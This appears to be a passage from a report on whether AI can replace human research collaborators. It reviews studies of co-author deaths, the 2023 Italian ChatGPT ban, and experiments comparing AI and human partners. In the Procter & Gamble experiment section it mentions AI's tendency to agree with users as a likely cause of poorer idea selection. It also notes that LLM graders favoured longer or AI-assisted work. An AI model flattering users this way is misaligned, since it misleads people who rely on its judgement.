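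### Which of these roles AI could fill

Most of these people did a great deal of work that AI can now do, though few of them only carried out instructions. The table lists them by role.

| Role | People who filled it | Can an AI partner fill it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | Marie Curie, Gerty Cori, Esther Lederberg | Yes in mathematics, with less evidence for laboratory science |
| Critic | Franklin, Donohue, Kahneman and Tversky for each other | Often, when someone asks |
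| Specialist | Pierre Curie, Donohue | Yes, where the knowledge is in print and correct |
| Executor | Mangold, Leavitt, Wu | Yes for calculation and code, no for grafting embryos by itself |
| Writer | Paulze-Lavoisier, Hardy | Yes, including translation |
| Someone who frees another's time | Caroline Herschel, Marie Pasteur | Yes for dictation and paperwork, no for the household |

An LLM could translate Kirwan's book in minutes and draft a reply to each of his arguments. It could do Wu's programming, and it could fill Hardy's role reasonably well, since nobody has to be polite to it or answer its messages. Many scientists now ask ChatGPT to refine their ideas, which is close to Carl Cori's job of turning a wild idea into a testable question.

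Donohue would be harder to replace. He knew that the textbooks were wrong, and an LLM trained on those textbooks would probably have repeated the mistake. Watson also had not asked him to check the shapes. Donohue objected because he shared the office and could see what Watson was doing. An AI partner with access to all of a project's files might also object without being asked, but only to errors that show up in the files.

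A critic the researcher knows well may also persist for longer. A scholar in Times Higher Education's *Academic partnerships* says that she could not challenge her own ideas the way her partner does, because she agrees completely with herself. A change of wording that one of them considers minor can turn out to be a major disagreement, and they sometimes argue about it for a long time. An LLM can argue for as long as the user likes, but it has no position to defend unless the user gives it one.

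Some partners also used their standing with other scientists. Pierre Curie introduced Marie to leading physicists, and his letter about the Nobel Prize mattered because he was a nominee. Paulze-Lavoisier invited her husband's opponents to the laboratory and wrote to them herself. An AI partner could have drafted the letters, but it would have had no standing with other scientists.

Leavitt and Wu both had jobs in execution, and both contributed ideas that came from doing that work, so we should be wary of dividing research too neatly into execution and judgement. If AI takes over such work, either the AI or someone looking closely at its results will have to notice the same things. But the alternative to AI may not be a human colleague in Leavitt's position, because her modern equivalent can have her own research group and might prefer to give the measuring to a machine.

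### Why famous pairs are a biased sample

People remember these partnerships because the research succeeded. Suppose 1,000 scientists work closely with a spouse, 1,000 work alone, and 1 percent of each group become famous. Working with a spouse makes no difference to fame in this example. Few people would write books about the 990 who worked with a spouse and did not become famous, but historians would still find ten famous scientists with devoted partners, and perhaps letters in which each partner said the work would have been impossible without the other.

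The Scientist's *When Two Scientists Fall in Love* cites a survey of 13 American universities in which 36 percent of academics had a partner who was also an academic. So some famous scientists would have had a talented spouse even if spouses had no effect on research.

The women in these stories are unusual too. *What Makes a Good Theory* quotes the historian Londa Schiebinger, who objects that biographies of women scientists concentrate on exceptional women and judge them by the standards of a male world. The chapters that the bookseller Akademika lists for *For Better or For Worse?* include some less famous couples, such as Anna and Phineas Whiting, who studied how sex is determined in a wasp, but even these couples published enough for a historian to find them.

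Which papers survived also biases the record. Paulze-Lavoisier worked on her husband's notebooks after his execution, and Margaret Huggins gave her own to an American observatory. Both women could decide what to keep. A wife who typed a manuscript had no such archive, and a bad collaboration that produced nothing left little to save. Famous cases therefore make collaborators look more brilliant than they usually were, and make typists and programmers look rarer than they were. Huerta-Sánchez and her colleagues went looking for the programmers only after seeing the film *Hidden Figures*.

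## What losing a collaborator costs

Economists have compared scientists' work before and after a collaborator suddenly died. This is the closest they have come to seeing how a career like Hardy's would have gone without a collaborator like Littlewood.

Sudden deaths, such as those from heart attacks, are better evidence of how losing a collaborator affects a scientist's output than other separations, because they don't depend on how the survivor's research is going. People often stop working together because a project is finished or going badly, so a fall in output may have caused the split. Comparing scientists who have good collaborators with those who don't is also weak evidence, because scientists choose their partners.

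Output also changes with age and funding, so survivors have to be compared with similar scientists who did not lose a co-author. Suppose the survivors published 20 papers each in the five years before the death and 19 in the five years after. If the comparison group went from 20 to 20.5, the death reduced each survivor's output by about 1.5 papers, or 7 percent. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

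### When an eminent scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) applied the method to 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. They chose the 112 from a list of 10,349 "stars" who had won large grants or major prizes, held many patents or been cited unusually often.

The researchers followed 5,267 co-authors of the stars who died, all on the staff of American medical schools. They matched nearly every one with a scientist of similar career age and publication record who had co-written papers with a star who lived. They weighted each paper by how often other researchers cite the journal it appeared in. This is a crude measure of quality, since a weak paper counts as much as an excellent one in the same journal.

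After the star's death, the co-authors' weighted output fell by about 8 percent relative to the comparison group. Some of that was inevitable because papers written with the star had to stop, but output fell by about 5 percent even when the researchers excluded those papers. The loss took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of recovery, so grief is unlikely to explain it. The researchers found no effect when they assigned made-up bereavement dates to the comparison scientists.

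### Ideas or labour

A star can help a co-author with ideas, labour, money or introductions. Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these kinds of help by checking which co-authors lost most once the star was gone. Co-authors whose star had sat on a government grant panel or been exceptionally well funded did not lose more than others. Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference.

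Output fell more for co-authors who worked on the same topics as the star scientist they lost. The researchers measured this overlap by counting the subject keywords the two scientists shared in papers they had not written together. Their estimates imply that the quarter of co-authors with the most overlap lost about 17 percent of their output, compared with 6.5 percent for the rest. The difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that the co-authors missed the star's ideas more than the star's labor, especially as most of them had no current project with the star.

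The study provides much less evidence about the value of labour, because the stars were established investigators whose students and technicians presumably did most of the bench work. Measuring that value would require studying laboratories that suddenly lost a technician.

The result for shared institutions also seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that teams in one place make more breakthroughs. Both could be right if being in the same building helps mainly while a project is under way, because these co-authors had last published with the star an average of nine years before the death.

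### Helpful colleagues

In *Reconceptualizing Stars*, Oettl (2012) distinguished scientists who produced a lot from scientists who helped others. He studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008, and counted someone as helpful if authors in the field's leading journal had thanked them unusually often.

The quality of co-authors' output fell by 16 percent when they lost someone both productive and helpful, relative to co-authors who lost an ordinary immunologist. The fall was 14 percent for those who lost someone helpful but of average productivity. Losing someone productive but rarely thanked made no detectable difference, though only 17 of the scientists who died fit this description, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

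In each case, the surviving collaborators published about as many papers as before, but in less-cited journals. The loss was larger when the dead scientist had given comments, criticism and advice than when they had provided materials, tests or technical work. Laboratories can get materials such as antibodies from someone else. Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure of help because authors sometimes thank eminent people to flatter them, but these findings are still some of the best evidence that critics improve research.

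These helpful scientists were also all co-authors. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, studied the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany to find out whether colleagues matter when they only work nearby. In April 1933 the government passed a law to remove Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from public employment, including the universities. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed about 14 percent of their physicists, 13 percent of their chemists and 18 percent of their mathematicians. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost nobody.

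Waldinger found that scientists who stayed in departments that had lost colleagues published about as much, and received about as many citations, as those in departments that had lost none, even when the dismissed colleagues had shared their specialism. However, losing a co-author of average quality lowered an average scientist's output by 12.5 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Waldinger could not estimate the effect in mathematics because only one mathematician who stayed had lost a co-author. The co-author figures come from the earlier working paper, since the abstract of the version published in 2012 mentions only the result for departments.

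Hook worries that researchers with a chatbot will stop visiting the colleagues down the corridor. Waldinger's results suggest that these researchers would publish only slightly fewer papers as a result, unless those colleagues were also their co-authors.

In Germany, losing a collaborator reduced scientists' output only if the partnership was recent, and their output recovered after some years. The American co-authors' output fell about as much for old partnerships as for recent ones, and never recovered. One possible reason for the difference is that many of the scientists dismissed in Germany were still alive and could have kept discussing research with their former colleagues by letter, as scientists of the time did.

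### Similar and different expertise

If a partner is valuable mainly for knowing different things, losing a specialist from another field should hurt most. Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, tested this using 9,263 pairings between 63 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly and their co-authors.

The study measured how far apart two researchers were by the journals they published in. Two journals that cite the same literature in the same proportions are at distance 0, and two that cite nothing in common are at distance 1. The distance between two researchers is the average journal distance over all pairings of one's papers with the other's. If one researcher published only in journal A, and the other published half her papers there and half in journal B, which is at distance 0.6 from A, the distance between them would be 0.3. The average distance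 between researchers in the study was 0.62.

The journal-weighted output of co-authors who had been close to the dead scientist fell by 18.3 percent relative to that of co-authors at a middling distance. Distant co-authors had no significant fall on this measure. Relative to the same middle group, the number of papers fell by 11.1 percent for close co-authors and 13.5 percent for distant ones.

Si and Wang think close partners pass on a deep understanding of a shared subject, while distant ones supply skills that are hard to find elsewhere. The result for distant partners is less certain, because the researchers chose the boundaries between the groups after looking at a plot of the data, and a formal test could not rule out a simpler pattern in which the loss just shrinks with distance.

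If they are right, an LLM's broad knowledge may make it better at replacing a specialist in a distant field than a colleague who has worked on the same problem for twenty years. Colleagues from other fields may well catch more errors, since their mistakes should differ most from one's own, but losing one did not noticeably lower the quality of what the survivor published.

### When outsiders gain

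When a scientist's death harms their co-authors, it can still help other people. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) compared the research areas in which 452 eminent life scientists had worked before they died with similar areas whose leading scientists lived.

After the scientists died, their collaborators published far fewer papers, while everybody else published 8.6 percent more on average. The additional papers were often by people new to the area, and an unusually large share became highly cited.

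The researchers found little sign that the stars had used their influence over funding or journals to keep others out. Newcomers seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a famous expert in that expert's field, since most of them entered areas that had lost an especially accomplished scientist. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's surviving collaborators were a close-knit group or had influence over grants and journals.

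The researchers don't conclude that stars are bad for science, given how much the stars had discovered themselves. The finding may also help explain why co-authors lose so much. Those who worked on a star's own topics were also the most exposed to new competitors, so some of their loss may have come from losing the star's protection rather than the star's ideas. An AI partner doesn't offer this protection, and science as a whole might be better off without such protection.

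### Losing access to AI

The same method can measure what AI is worth to the people who use it. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and Italians could not officially use it again until late that month. The studies of the ban are of programmers, because the code-sharing site GitHub records their daily activity. There does not seem to be a comparable study of scientists.

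Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and three other European countries during the first four working days of the ban. Experienced Italian programmers did about as much as before, apart from a small fall in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced ones did more, and were about 10 percent more likely to produce any output in the first two days. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a brief drop in software releases instead.

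Four days is very short for software projects. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months around the same ban and found that losing ChatGPT reduced coding work by 6.4 percent. In its data, beginners lost the most, which is the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

This 6.4 percent is not comparable with the 5 to 8 percent for losing a star. It is an average over all Italian developers on the site, including those who had never used ChatGPT. If a third of them had used it, the loss per user would be about 19 percent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that many could get around the ban with software that hides a user's location, although Bonabi and colleagues think this made little difference. Other AI tools, including GitHub's own coding assistant, also stayed available.

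The tools of 2023 were also far weaker than today's. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate that early tools, which complete a line or block of code, raised coding activity by 40 percent, and that the cumulative gain with autonomous agents is 180 percent, though the gains in finished software are much smaller. A ban now would presumably hurt programmers more than it did then. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries through four days without an LLM. Such diaries can show how people cope but not how much output they lose.

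### What an AI partner would have to match

An AI partner would have to raise a scientist's output by about 5 to 8 percent to replace one star among her past co-authors, and by about 12 to 17 percent to replace a recent partner or a good critic. These estimates already account for time spent coordinating, because a scientist who loses a partner also gets back the time she spent on meetings and emails. Estimates of AI's benefit should likewise subtract the time spent briefing it and checking its work.

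This loss is small enough that the time AI saves could match it in quantity. If a scientist spends a fifth of her time on tasks that AI lets her do 1.9 times as fast, the average estimate in OpenAI's survey, she saves about 9.5 percent of her working time. But the surviving collaborators in Oettl's study published as many papers as before, and the quality of their work fell. AI makes up for that only if it helps her choose better questions or catch more mistakes, either directly or by giving her more time to do so.

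Replacing one collaborator is also much easier than replacing all of them. The co-authors in the study of 112 deaths had worked with about three other stars on average, and could turn to those stars or to anyone else they knew. A scientist who lost every colleague at once would probably lose more than the sum of the separate losses, because no colleagues would be left to take over what the others had done.

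Losing a spouse or daily partner could have a much larger effect than these averages show, because half of the stars' co-authors had written only one paper with them. Azoulay and colleagues examined pairs with ten or more joint papers separately and found no significantly larger loss. But these were only about one pair in twenty, and the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a further fall of around 15 percent. The surviving co-authors also had 24 years of experience on average. The effect was largest for younger scientists and disappeared among those more than 25 years into their careers.

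However, most people's partners are not stars, and Azoulay and colleagues expect co-authors to lose less when a less eminent scientist dies. Studying spouses directly would be difficult, because a widow's research may suffer from grief or from running the household alone, regardless of what her husband contributed to her work. A wife who kept the notebooks but was never named as an author would also be missing from the data.

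## How AI partners compare with human partners in experiments

Studies of co-authors' deaths show what scientists lose when a human partner dies, but not whether an AI partner would have made up for the loss. Testing that requires experiments that compare people working with a colleague to people doing similar work with an AI system. Only a few experiments have done this with research tasks, and most of the tasks took a day or less.

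A person working with AI can do better than she would alone but worse than the AI would alone. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, a program reads 90, and the two together read 85. The program has helped her, but it would have read five more scans correctly without her. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Tasks that involved creating content were an exception, according to the summary of the meta-analysis in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026).

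The systems in those studies were much weaker than today's, so the average is mainly of historical interest. The distinction still matters because most of the later experiments had no group in which AI worked alone. They can test whether a person does better with an AI partner than with a human one, but not whether the AI would have done as well without the person.

### Students with AI and students with each other

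For *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), Chen, Pradhan and colleagues had 35 student teams write one-page research proposals on machine learning and language processing. Each team received a question, such as how to predict a paper's citations or how to tell whether a student or an AI had written a report. The teams submitted a proposal and, a week later, a revision. Of the 70 proposals, 36 came from people working with AI and 34 from people working with each other. In the questionnaires, the researchers identified 19 students who had worked with AI and 31 who had worked with other students, so a typical AI team was probably one student and a typical human team two.

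Human reviewers marked each proposal from 1 to 5 for overall quality.

| | First version | Revised version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 3.39 | 3.52 | +0.13 |
| With other students | 3.29 | 3.53 | +0.24 |

Across both versions, the AI-assisted proposals scored 0.04 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Revision helped both groups, raising scores by 0.18 points on average. The human teams improved more, but that difference could also be due to chance.

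The study was too small to show that the two kinds of partner are equally good. Its margin of error runs from 0.31 points in favour of the human teams to 0.40 in favour of the AI teams. The study could have missed a real difference twice as large as the benefit of revising.

A more serious weakness is that AI teams and human teams worked on the same question in only one case out of 20. One question was how to predict house prices, and another was how to tell whether a model's training data had included a given text. If the AI teams happened to get questions easy enough to raise their marks by 0.3 points, equal marks would hide a human advantage of 0.3 points. This problem doesn't affect the measured benefit of revision, which compares each team with itself.

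Chen, Pradhan and colleagues also do not name the AI system. Students who used it found that it sped up their thinking less than they had expected, but also took less effort to correct.

The researchers then gave the same proposals to four LLMs to mark. GPT-4.1, whose marks came closest to the reviewers', gave the AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 across six ratings and the others 3.76, while the human reviewers gave both groups 3.61. GPT-4.1 and the reviewers disagreed most on how broadly an idea would apply, where GPT-4.1 rated the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher than the others and the reviewers rated them 0.16 points lower.

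This preference is small, and a direct test of whether GPT-4.1 favoured AI-assisted work more than the reviewers did gave a borderline result. The preference may also be due only to the questions that the AI teams were given. If it is real, it could mislead anyone who drafts with one model and checks with another, because the second model may rate a draft as improved when no human reader would notice an improvement.

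### One person with AI against two colleagues

The best-known experiment took place at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 employees to work on new product ideas in a one-day workshop, alone or in pairs, with or without GPT-4. (An earlier version of the paper reports 776 participants.) Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, and they met by video call. Experts then marked the solutions without knowing which came from pairs or which involved AI.

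The table compares each arrangement with people who worked alone without AI. The middle column is in standard deviations, which measure how widely the solo workers' marks were spread. Of the solo workers' solutions, 5.8 percent ranked in the top tenth of all solutions.

| Arrangement | Gain in quality | Share ranked in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
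| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

If the marks follow a bell curve, the average solution from a pair scored higher than about 60 percent of solutions from people working alone, and the average solution from one person with AI scored higher than about 64 percent. These results are too close to tell which kind of partner helped more. But a pair uses twice as much staff time, so one person with AI was a much cheaper way for the company to get similar quality. *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* had already stated a similar conclusion in its title.

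 That 2024 laboratory experiment randomly assigned 435 people, in 122 teams, to have no AI, one shared ChatGPT account or one account each.

Among people with AI, having a human partner barely changed the average quality of the work. A partner may have mattered more for the best work. Pairs with AI reached the top tenth about twice as often as individuals with AI, although that difference is also borderline. A company or laboratory pursues only its best ideas, so it might reasonably care more about how often work reaches the top tenth than about average quality.

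People also seemed to choose better without AI. Everyone wrote five short ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for the groups with AI and 20 percent for a random pick. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas because all five of theirs tended to be better. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests several reasons for the poorer choices, including AI's tendency to agree with users and people's weaker grasp of ideas they had not fully worked out themselves.

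GPT-4 also did some of a specialist's job. Among employees working alone without it, technical staff proposed technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when employees used it. Employees who rarely developed products gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI and almost nothing from a human partner, though the estimate for a human partner is very rough.

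Enthusiasm, energy and excitement rose more among people working alone with AI than among people working in pairs without it, which Hook would find worrying.

The human partners in this experiment had several disadvantages. They were paired at random for a day, so they lacked the shared history that made Hardy and Littlewood efficient. The groups with AI had an hour's training in how to use it and a list of recommended prompts, while the pairs had no equivalent training in working together. AI also lengthened the solutions from about 380 words to nearly 900, and markers may score longer answers more generously.

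Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences. The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it is hard to know how much those participants added. Developing product ideas also differs from doing research, and GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the experiment is best treated as evidence of what a weak AI partner could already do in 2024.

### A contest in building theories

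A more recent experiment did test AI working alone. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026) gave the same problem to 13 professors, 60 doctoral students and 25 AI set-ups, including versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. The professors and students could not use AI.

The problem was to predict which academic papers discuss racial inequality and which discuss gender inequality. Contestants saw a list of 13 features of a paper, such as its field and the estimated share of women among its authors. They chose the five they thought would predict best, and said whether each made the topic more or less likely. They then chose three pairs of features, out of 78, that they expected to matter in combination, and wrote a theory to explain their choices. The researchers had worked out the answers beforehand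 by running statistical models on tens of thousands of papers.

For single features, the score is

(*r* − *w*) / 5

where *r* is the number of correct features chosen with the right direction and *w* the number chosen with the wrong direction. Somebody who picks three correct features with the right direction, one with the wrong direction and one that is not among the answers scores (3 − 1)/5 = 0.4. The score for pairs works the same way, with 3 in place of 5. Guessing at random gives zero on average.

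The researchers also pooled each group's predictions by averaging them, which lets individual mistakes cancel out.

| Task | Average scientist | Average AI | Scientists pooled | AI pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, single features | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Gender, single features | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Race, pairs of features | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Gender, pairs of features | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

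The average AI matched or beat the average scientist on every task, with a large lead on one. Pooling predictions helped the scientists more than the AI systems on single features, putting the scientists clearly ahead on race. Their advantage remained when the researchers compared groups of equal size. The AI systems gained less because their predictions were more alike, so fewer of their mistakes cancelled out. On the last task, only the 17 scientists who had published on inequality did better than chance, and their lead over the AI systems (0.12 against −0.01) was borderline.

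Two professors preferred the AI's theories without knowing who had written them, as did GPT-5.5, which marked all the theories. The AI's theories were two to three times as long as the humans' and proposed more causal steps. GPT-5.5 gave higher marks to theories with more steps, but extra steps were not associated with more accurate predictions. A scientist who chose a partner by how impressive its theories look would therefore overestimate the AI, although its predictions were also good.

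The contestants then saw the answers and could revise their theories. The AI systems rewrote theirs more than the scientists did, but how much they rewrote had little to do with how wrong their predictions had been. Scientists rewrote more when their predictions had been worse. When a human colleague abandons a theory, it is therefore a much stronger sign that the evidence went against it than when an AI system does.

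The study covered only one social science topic, inequality, and 54 of the 60 doctoral students had never published on it. Many of the students came from operations management, computing and statistics. The 25 AI set-ups were also less varied than they might appear, since 14 were versions of either ChatGPT (nine) or Claude (five). Predicting patterns in published papers may suit AI systems because they are trained on so many of them.

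Li and colleagues propose that the best team might be several scientists with one strong AI. The AI would predict well on its own, but a second AI would add little because it would make many of the same mistakes. Each additional scientist would be more likely to add something different. Wallsten used the reverse arrangement in his broadband study, with one economist directing several AI assistants.

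Nobody has tested the proposal. The contest's data are public, so a researcher could average one AI's predictions with those of five scientists without running a new experiment. That would test only pooling, though, and members of a real team talk before they answer. If the AI answers first, as it usually will, the scientists may settle on its answer, as Anderson and Kilduff's groups did, and lose the variety that made them worth including. A team could prevent this by having everyone write down a prediction before anyone opens a chatbot.

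### AI as a critic

Oettl's results suggested that comments and criticism are among the most valuable things a collaborator gives. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, tested AI in this role on 31,020 manuscripts posted on arXiv in the first half of 2024. They randomly chose about half of the manuscripts and emailed the authors a link to comments an LLM had written about their work. The other authors received no email.

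Over the next month, the papers with AI comments averaged 0.044 revisions each, compared with 0.039 for the rest. The researchers report this as a 12.55 percent increase, but the absolute difference is small, at 0.005 revisions per paper, or one extra revision for every 200 papers.

Most authors do not revise a preprint in any given month, and many of these authors presumably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments must be larger. The comments also arrived one to five months after the paper went online, whereas a colleague would normally have read the draft before then, when it was easier to change.

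A revision does not always improve a paper. An author may follow bad advice, or add three paragraphs to answer a mistaken criticism. An email about her paper may simply remind her to correct a spelling error she had known about for weeks. If the comments persuade her that the paper is fine as it is, or help her with the next one, the experiment records no effect.

Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions in an analysis they describe as exploratory. They found signs of more changes to the content, with little difference in language and formatting. This result makes the spelling explanation less likely, but nobody judged whether the new versions were better. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues had reviewers mark both versions of each student proposal, so their finding that revision helps is more convincing.

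The control group causes a similar difficulty. Those authors received no email, so some of the effect may come from hearing that somebody had taken an interest in the paper. The researchers considered sending an email without comments but thought authors would dismiss it as spam. Comments from a human reader would have made a better comparison for anyone deciding between a colleague and a chatbot, though it would have been hard to find people to read 15,000 manuscripts.

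The effect was concentrated among less established authors. Revisions rose by about 19 percent for early-career authors, 20 percent for those with few well-cited papers, and 20 percent for papers whose authors all worked outside English-speaking countries. Papers with short reference lists had the largest increase, at 26 percent. The researchers found no clear effect for the more established groups, but the difference between the two kinds of author is less certain than it looks from the separate results.

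This pattern is consistent with AI helping most where colleagues are scarce, but it may also mean that experienced authors ignore unsolicited email. Authors who received comments used AI slightly more in their own writing over the following year, judging by software that estimates how much of a text an LLM produced.

### When AI produces more than a team can read

These experiments mostly gave each person or pair one AI partner. Research teams are often larger, and each member may have a private conversation with a different model. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* describes three teams of four AI researchers trying to write an empirical paper in 100 minutes, using Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked.

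AI can easily produce work faster than a team can check it, as happened in this pilot. Suppose each of four researchers gets a page from an AI every ten minutes, and a page takes five minutes to check. After an hour they have 24 pages, which would take each researcher two hours to check in full. If they divide the pages, they can finish in half an hour, but each has checked only a quarter of the work and has to trust the others about the rest. A faster model makes the backlog worse unless it also makes pages quicker to check.

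In the sprint, an observer sat with each team and noted what it did with the AI's output. In 33 recorded exchanges, the teams accepted the output once and modified it five times. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27. A researcher may have decided silently, or the observer may have been too busy to write the decision down, so the missing decisions don't prove that the teams used unchecked material. But members of two teams admitted that they had continued when they should have been checking.

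The private sessions also caused problems. One team received a summary that Claude had written for one of its members, full of abbreviations the others could not follow. Another team sat idle, waiting for someone to choose a dataset. A participant wrote that AI was "a multiplier for personal work, not team work". When the organisers asked what they would change, the teams wanted to do the stages together, one after another, and none wanted a stronger model. One participant asked for a way to share sessions.

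About half an hour in, one of the teams decided to design its experiment without AI. This was a sensible use of limited attention, since a mistake in the design would have spoiled all the work that followed.

The experiment had no group without AI, and any four people writing a paper in 100 minutes will probably cut corners and lose track of each other. The participants were also volunteers from one organisation. An automated system given the same topic wrote a complete paper in the time that remained, but nobody marked its paper or the teams' papers, so the experiment can't show whether the people were an advantage.

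Requiring colleagues to share one AI went badly in one large experiment. Farach and colleagues gave 194 pairs of employees at Gap, the clothing company, half an hour to write a one-page plan. Half of the pairs used Microsoft Copilot however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. The pairs who had to use the transcript were much less likely to produce a document, and their documents scored about 5 points lower out of 22.

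Of the 165 people whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 could not meet their partner and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed. The two groups also worked at different times of day, and an LLM that was sensitive to length marked their work. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against sharing an AI, and better evidence that coordinating with a partner can use up the time for a half-hour task, with or without AI.

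People worked alone in the second part of each session. Those whose training had presented AI as a "thought partner" wrote more of the very best documents than those who had been taught only how to operate it. Discussing work with AI may therefore be more useful than asking it for drafts, though this result has the same problems of timing and marking.

### Where the experiments agree

On short tasks that end in a page of text, working with an AI partner produces about the same average quality as working with a human partner supplied by the experimenters. This was already true of GPT-4 in 2024, and no later experiment has found a clear human advantage. For this kind of work, good evidence supports the claim that AI can do a collaborator's job at lower cost.

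The experiments also suggest that deciding which ideas are good is now harder than producing them. People with AI picked their best idea less often, markers rewarded elaborate theories that predicted no better, and the teams in the sprint could not keep up with their own output. Each finding has weaknesses, but the findings come from different tasks and models.

The table lists what limits each experiment most.

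| Experiment | Who took part | AI system | Length of the task | Did AI also work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Pradhan and colleagues | Students | Not named | Two drafts, a week apart | No |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Company staff | GPT-4 | One day | No |
| Li and colleagues | Doctoral students and professors | 25 set-ups, most from 2026 | About two hours | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Authors of preprints | An LLM from 2024 | One email | No |
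| Farach and colleagues | Company staff | Microsoft Copilot | Half an hour | No |
| *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* | AI researchers | Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot | 100 minutes | Yes, but nobody marked the result |

The older models in these experiments probably make AI look worse than it is now. A stronger model should have better ideas and make fewer mistakes, which would widen its lead on average quality and leave people less to check, but people would still read at the same speed.

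Experiments with students probably understate the value of human partners. Two students on the same course know much the same things, so they have little of the differing expertise that is the main reason for teamwork under the burden of knowledge. Pairing a biologist with a statistician would be a fairer test. The Procter & Gamble pairs, who came from different departments, did gain something from each other.

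Short tasks leave out much of what defenders of human colleagues value, such as learning a trade over time or noticing in conversation that a friend is using the wrong shapes from a textbook. Azoulay, Oettl and Waldinger measured the losses when scientists lost partners they had chosen themselves, whereas most of these experiments assigned a partner for an afternoon. Short tasks also favor AI because they don't require it to remember work from a month earlier.

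## Whether scientists now work alone more often

If scientists are replacing colleagues with AI in their everyday work, single-author papers should eventually become more common, because someone who no longer needs a co-author can publish alone.

The average number of authors per paper can rise even when solo papers become more common. Suppose a field publishes ten papers, two by single authors and eight by teams of five, for an average of 4.2 authors. A few years later, three of its ten papers have one author and the other seven have teams of seven. The average has risen to 5.2, but the share of solo papers has also risen, from 20 to 30 percent. AI could cause both changes at once if it lets some people finish a project alone and helps others run a bigger one.

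### A long decline comes to a halt

Matsui measured the share of solo papers in 26 fields using OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. For each field, Matsui fitted one trend line to 2018–2021 and another to 2022–2025, then subtracted the first slope from the second. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A positive difference means the solo share either started rising or fell more slowly than before.

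The difference was positive in 23 of the 26 fields. It was largest in engineering, at 2.5 percentage points a year, and was about 1.7 points in computer science, psychology and mathematics. Chemistry and physics hardly changed. Matsui's explanation is that AI can write a psychologist's code or run the statistics, but it cannot operate a chemist's equipment.

However, the solo share rose in only 11 of the fields. Across all fields, it fell by 2.9 points in 2022, rose by 0.1 in 2023, and fell by 0.6 in 2024 and 0.3 in 2025. The decline had mostly stopped after 2022, which is not quite the return described in the title of Matsui's paper.

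A field's solo share can change because people work differently or because different people are publishing. To separate the two, Matsui calculated the chance that someone who published anything in a given year published at least one paper alone, holding constant the mix of fields, career lengths, citations and productivity. That chance had been falling by about 0.9 percentage points a year on most of Matsui's measures, and after 2022 it levelled off or rose. The change was larger among people who had published nothing alone in their previous 14 active years, or ever. This suggests that some habitual collaborators had started writing alone, although Matsui compared similar authors in different years rather than following the same people.

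Engineering is the exception because it had the largest change in solo share, yet a given engineer's chance of publishing alone barely changed. The change in share must come mostly from which engineers and journals are in the data. If a catalogue adds a journal full of solo papers, the field's solo share rises even though nobody has changed how they work. When Matsui kept only journals and conferences that had published in every year from 2018 to 2024, the change in engineering's solo share dropped from 2.5 percentage points to 0.65.

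Matsui also examined the subjects of solo papers, using software that places papers on similar subjects close together. After 2022, a typical solo writer's solo papers covered a 23 percent narrower range of subjects than a typical co-author's joint papers. The solo papers were no further from the writer's earlier joint work, so the writers did not seem to have gone solo to pursue a new interest. Matsui concludes that they were doing alone part of the work they used to do with others.

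That fits the idea of AI replacing co-authors, but joint papers probably covered a wider range long before ChatGPT, because co-authors bring their own interests to a project. The comparison covers only papers from 2022 onwards, so it cannot show that the gap is new.

### A sharper rise on arXiv

Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the share of new arXiv papers with a single author fell every year from 20.6 percent in 2015 to 10.9 percent in 2024. It rose slightly to 11.2 percent in 2025 and then climbed quickly.

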